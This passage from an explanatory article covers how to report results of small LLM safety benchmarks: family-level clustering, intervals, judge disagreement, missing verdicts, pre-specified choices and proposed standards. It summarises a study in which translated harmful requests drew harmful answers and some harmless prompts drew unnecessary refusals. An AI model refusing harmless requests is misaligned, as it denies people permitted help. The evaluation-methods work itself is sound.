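The usual results line for the invented benchmark would be "Model X violated the policy in 30% of scenarios, compared with 20% for model Y." Both numbers are correct, and most readers would conclude that Y is safer. But the line omits judge B's verdicts on the same answers, which suggest that X is safer.

Many published results contain little more. Arawjo cites a review of over 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing compares which sources of uncertainty six widely used benchmarks account for. MMLU, SWE-bench and ARC-AGI account for none of the listed sources. AILuminate, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena account for the choice of items, but not for wording or temperature. AILuminate combines several judges, but its interval does not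 include their disagreement.

### A reporting format

The table lists what a small safety benchmark should report and the mistake that each item helps to prevent.

| What to state | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Target quantity: these scenarios or others like them, this judge or any reasonable judge | Using an interval to answer a question it doesn't address |
| Numbers of families, scenarios and runs | Taking 40 variants of eight stories for 40 unrelated tests |
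| Clustering unit | Counting variants or repeats as independent evidence |
| Interval method | Trusting an interval that is too narrow for eight families, or has no width at 0% |
| Intraclass correlation | Adding variants to the next version when only new families would help |
| Violations in each family | Missing a story that fails every time because the average looks moderate |
| Leave-one-family-out range | Drawing a general conclusion from one story |
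| Judge model, dated version, full instructions and settings | Mistaking a change in the judge for a change in the target model |
| Repeat agreement | Blaming the judge's random variation on its instructions |
| Rate under each judge | Treating one judge's threshold as a property of the target model |
| Human labels, how the evaluator chose them, and the judge's estimated error rates | Taking agreement between judges for accuracy |
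| Missing verdicts and how the evaluator counted them | Reporting a low rate because the judge refused to read the worst answers |
| What the evaluator fixed in advance | Picking the most convenient judge, prompt or comparison afterwards |

When verdicts are missing, the violation rate is easy to report as a range. Suppose judge A had returned two unreadable replies for model X and found 12 violations in the other 38 answers. The rate would be 30% if both missing answers were safe and 35% if both were violations. Dropping the two answers gives 31.6%, which assumes that unreadable replies are no more common for violations than for safe answers.

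The last item matters because a choice made after scoring can unintentionally bias the result. In the invented data, judges' strictness has a standard deviation of about 13 points. An evaluator who tried three such judges and published the lowest rate would, on average, report a rate 11 points below the average across judges, and no interval around that rate would correct the bias.

### A complete report for models X and Y

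The paragraph and table below report the invented results in this format. The repeat agreement and the lack of missing verdicts are new invented details. The other figures come from the data and calculations in earlier sections.

> We tested models X and Y on 40 scenarios, five from each of eight stories, with one answer per scenario. The results estimate how often judge A would find violations in other stories of the kind we write. Before scoring, we chose the main judge (A), the judges used as checks (B and C), the comparison between X and Y, and the interval method. The appendix gives each judge's dated version, instructions and settings. Judge A found violations in 30% of X's answers (95% interval 8% to 68%) and 20% of Y's (5% to 52%), a difference of 10 points (−3 to 23). Judge B found more violations in Y's answers than in X's. Judge C scored only X and found violations in 17.5% of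 its answers. The intervals treat stories as the sampling unit and use a t distribution with seven degrees of freedom, on the logit scale for rates. Under judge A, the intraclass correlation is 0.62 for X and 0.34 for Y. Leaving out one story at a time gives rates from 20% to 34% for X and from 11% to 23% for Y. When we rescored all 80 answers, judge A repeated 79 verdicts and judge B repeated 78. All replies were readable. People labelled 16 of X's answers, two chosen at random from each story. On these, judge A had raised two false alarms and missed no violations. Correcting for these errors lowers X's estimated rate to 17.5% (3% to 63%). Nobody labelled Y's answers, so we cannot correct Y's rate. We do not conclude that either model is safer.

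| | Judge A (main) | Judge B (check) | Violations in F1 to F8, judge A | Violations in F1 to F8, judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 30% (8% to 68%) | 45% (17% to 77%) | 5, 4, 1, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0 | 5, 5, 3, 1, 0, 0, 3, 1 |
| Model Y | 20% (5% to 52%) | 52.5% (21% to 82%) | 4, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 5, 5, 4, 2, 0, 0, 4, 1 |
| X minus Y | 10 points (−3 to 23) | −7.5 points (−16 to 1) | 1, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, −1, −1, 0, 0, −1, 0 |

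The results don't support the conclusion that Y is safer, which most readers would draw from the one-line version. The interval for the difference includes zero under both judges, and the sign of the difference depends on which judge the evaluator uses.

A claim that X's violation rate is above 5% is better supported, because it holds under all three judges. But the interval corrected with human labels extends down to about 3%, so the evaluator can't yet say that people would find violations in more than 5% of answers.

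The claim that model X can fail in the F1 story holds whichever judge is used. Judges A and B flagged all five of its answers, judge C flagged three, and human readers confirmed the failure in both answers they read. One confirmed example is enough to show that a failure can happen, so this claim doesn't need a confidence interval. For a small benchmark this may be the most useful result, because a developer can act on it without knowing the overall failure rate.

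A careful report would say that the comparison between X and Y likely depends on the judge, but that this is not established, because the t interval and the wild cluster bootstrap gave different indications of how strong the evidence is.

### Source families and a second judge in a multilingual benchmark

Published reports already do parts of this well. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in English also refuse them in other languages. A language model replaced the harmful phrases in each request with blanks, translated the template and filled the blanks again, sometimes with local groups or events. This turned 200 HarmBench requests into 216,486 prompts in 60 languages, including harmless versions for measuring unnecessary refusals.

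A family is all the prompts derived from one request, and Neuwinger and colleagues resample whole families to compute their main intervals. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct gave harmful answers to none of the original English requests and to 13.7% of the translated prompts, with an interval from 12.2% to 15.2%. If the model answered all of the roughly 170,000 translated prompts, treating them as independent would have given an interval about 0.3 percentage points wide instead of 3.

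The bootstrap interval for the English requests is 0.0% to 0.0%, but the exact one-sided upper limit for 200 independent requests is 1.5%. Using that limit still leaves a clear gap between English and translated prompts.

Neuwinger and colleagues use a different unit, treating each of 58 languages as one observation, to test whether local references make prompts more dangerous than plain translations. Local references raised the rate for Apertus-8B by 2.25 points, with an interval from 1.28 to 3.24. But the prompts in every language come from the same 200 requests, so a few unusual requests could shift the results for many languages in the same direction. The interval accounts for how the result might vary with other languages, but not with new requests. When they resample requests instead, the separate intervals for the two rates are 8.4% to 11.9% and 8.4% to 16.5%. Resampling requests to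 compute an interval for the paired difference would show whether the increase is likely to hold for new requests.

All these intervals also hold the judge fixed. The main judge was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, and two Llama models rescored 5,000 answers. The judges agreed well on whether a model had refused a harmless request (κ = 0.90). On harmful requests κ was 0.40 and 0.46, mostly because the main judge was stricter. Of the answers that it and Llama-3.3-70B both scored, the main judge flagged 1,134, and Llama-3.3-70B flagged only 523 of those.

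The main findings on safety training also held under the two check judges. Training reduced harmful answers in all eight comparisons under these judges, by 6.5 to 17.0 points, compared with 8.4 to 13.7 points under the main judge. The translation gap was less consistent across judges. It appeared in three of four cases under the main judge. All three of those gaps also appeared under Llama-3.3-70B, and two appeared under Llama Guard.

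The check covered versions of two 8-billion-parameter models, so Olmo's 13.7% still depends on one judge. A more lenient judge would probably give a lower rate, although the gap from English might remain. The human study can't settle this because participants assessed the prompts, not the judge's verdicts on answers. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones, so some refusals that the benchmark counts as unnecessary may have been reasonable.

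### Repeat scoring and uncertain ranks in CESBench

*CESBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 380 questions about protecting cryptographic devices from physical attack. The benchmark measures skill rather than safety, but two of its four equally weighted task types need a judge. In one, the model decides whether a security claim is true and justifies its answer, and in the other it diagnoses an engineering problem.

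Zhou and colleagues checked the judge in three ways. They ran it again on 100 answers, had a second judge score the same 100, and had the first author score 251 answers without seeing the judge's scores or the models' names. The table uses an agreement coefficient that equals 1 when two sets of scores match exactly. (It is an intraclass correlation between raters, not the correlation between scenarios in a family.)

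| Compared with the judge's original scores | Agreement, justified claims | Agreement, diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Same judge again | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Second judge | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Human rater | 0.87 | 0.78 |

Agreement falls at each step, so repeat scoring alone would have greatly overstated it. The judge's scores were 3.6 points higher than the human rater's for diagnoses and 2.3 points lower for justified claims. Only the difference for diagnoses was statistically significant.

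GLM-5.2 had the highest overall score, 83.6%, but Zhou and colleagues don't present it as the clear winner. When they resampled the questions, it came first only 69% of the time. The top five models are within 3.4 points of one another, and no two of them differ significantly. Each of the five scores significantly higher than the sixth, which is 6.8 points below the fifth. Reporting how often a model ranks first is a good way to stop readers from treating a list of scores as a settled order.

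The 69% reflects only the choice of questions. GLM-5.2 leads Kimi-K2.6 by 1.1 points, and each task type contributes a quarter of the score, so the lead would disappear if the judge favoured GLM-5.2 over Kimi-K2.6 by 4.4 points on diagnoses alone. That gap is only slightly more than the judge's average difference from the human rater. The second judge scored answers from four models, including three of the top five, so the check can't show whether the full ranking would change.

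Zhou and colleagues found no sign that the gap between judge and human rater depended on a model's score. But with 11 models, a rank correlation has to be above about 0.6 to be statistically significant, so their test could have missed a moderate trend.

The resampling also treats questions as independent. This is more reasonable here than for prompts generated from templates, because experts wrote each question separately. But several questions often cover the same topic, and the interval doesn't account for how scores might change with other topics.

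The benchmark's main finding is much less sensitive to any of this. In 88.5% of cases, models correctly decided whether a claim was true, but they earned only 53.4% of the marks for justifying their correct answers. An error of a few points in the judge's scores cannot explain that gap.

### What proposed standards ask for

Weng and colleagues proposed the Judge Card in May 2026 as a short, standard description of a safety judge. It gives the model version, the audit date, the number of repeat runs, the required output format and the rule for reading replies. It also summarises how the judge performed on their tests with equivalent policies and with deliberately changed ones. When many replies from Gemini 3 Flash were unreadable, they reported a range of scores on the card instead of dropping those replies without saying so.

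The card combines the test results into one score between 0 and 1, which is less useful. The score starts at 1 and loses points for three faults:

- changed verdicts after an equivalent rewrite of the policy, beyond the judge's normal noise;
- changes in the wrong direction when the policy becomes more lenient;
- the share of all changed verdicts that fell on clear cases after an equivalent rewrite.

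The last fault dominates the score, even though it includes ordinary noise. It is the only reason GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.54, below GPT-5.4-mini's 0.70. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't validated the weights, so they print the separate results. An evaluator should copy the configuration and the separate results but leave out the combined score.

Weng and colleagues also recommend a new card for each policy. Even a complete card describes only the judge, so it can't replace the rate under a second judge or human labels on the target model's answers.

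Government guidance is less specific. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary guidelines, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run them, and analyse and report the results. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early October. Researchers at Princeton University noted in a comment that the draft focuses on capabilities, although it says many of its practices also apply to other kinds of behaviour. They asked NIST to make reliability a separate objective of evaluation, alongside accuracy.

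A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not fill this gap. It excludes interpreting results and testing safeguards, including automated tests of refusals. For agents, it refers readers to AI 800-2 and other documents.

According to Arawjo, proposed guidelines from NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute call for confidence intervals and some way of dealing with judge errors. But such guidelines often don't specify methods, and the more specific advice tends to assume large benchmarks. An evaluator with eight families could follow the general advice by publishing a percentile bootstrap interval, which would be too narrow.

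### Cost, clutter and choosing from a range

Most of the longer report format costs a small team nothing, because the evaluator already has the information or can calculate it from existing verdicts. The exceptions are repeat scoring, other judges and human labels.

Judge calls are often cheap. Messing paid about $12 for the roughly 50,000 calls in the AILuminate study. At that price, scoring the 80 answers from models X and Y twice with each of two judges would take 320 calls and cost less than ten cents. Larger judges and long agent transcripts cost much more, but rescoring a random subset would still reveal a large disagreement. Human labels usually cost the most, so a team with little money should start with two answers from each family.

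Listing thirteen statistics for every model clutters a results section, so a short report could print the violation rate, its interval, the eight per-family counts and the rate under a second judge, and put everything else in an appendix. When families are equal in size and each scenario has one yes-or-no verdict, a reader can use the counts to recompute the violation rate, its interval, the intraclass correlation and the leave-one-family-out range. With counts for both models, the reader can also recompute the paired comparison. Zhou and colleagues publish their results for every question, so other researchers can redo the analysis under different assumptions.

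A more serious objection is that reporting several rates lets people quote whichever one they like. A developer could quote model X's 17.5% under judge C, and a critic could quote the 45% under judge B. But in a one-line report, the evaluator makes that choice, perhaps after seeing all three results, and readers never learn about the alternatives.

Naming the main judge before scoring limits this freedom. The evaluator can also set a decision rule in advance. For example, the report could call one model safer only if the main judge's interval excludes zero and the second judge gives a difference in the same direction. Under that rule, models X and Y remain unranked. If someone quotes judge C's 17.5%, readers can see from the report that judge C was not the main judge.

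Using more than one judge also reduces how much a developer can raise a score by trying many configurations and publishing the best. Messing simulated this with scores from 1 to 5. A developer who tried ten configurations, each with one judge and one wording, gained 0.26 points on average without any real improvement. Averaging over three judges and five wordings cut that gain by 46%. Because some of the gain remains, an evaluator who averages over judges still needs to state how many configurations they tried.
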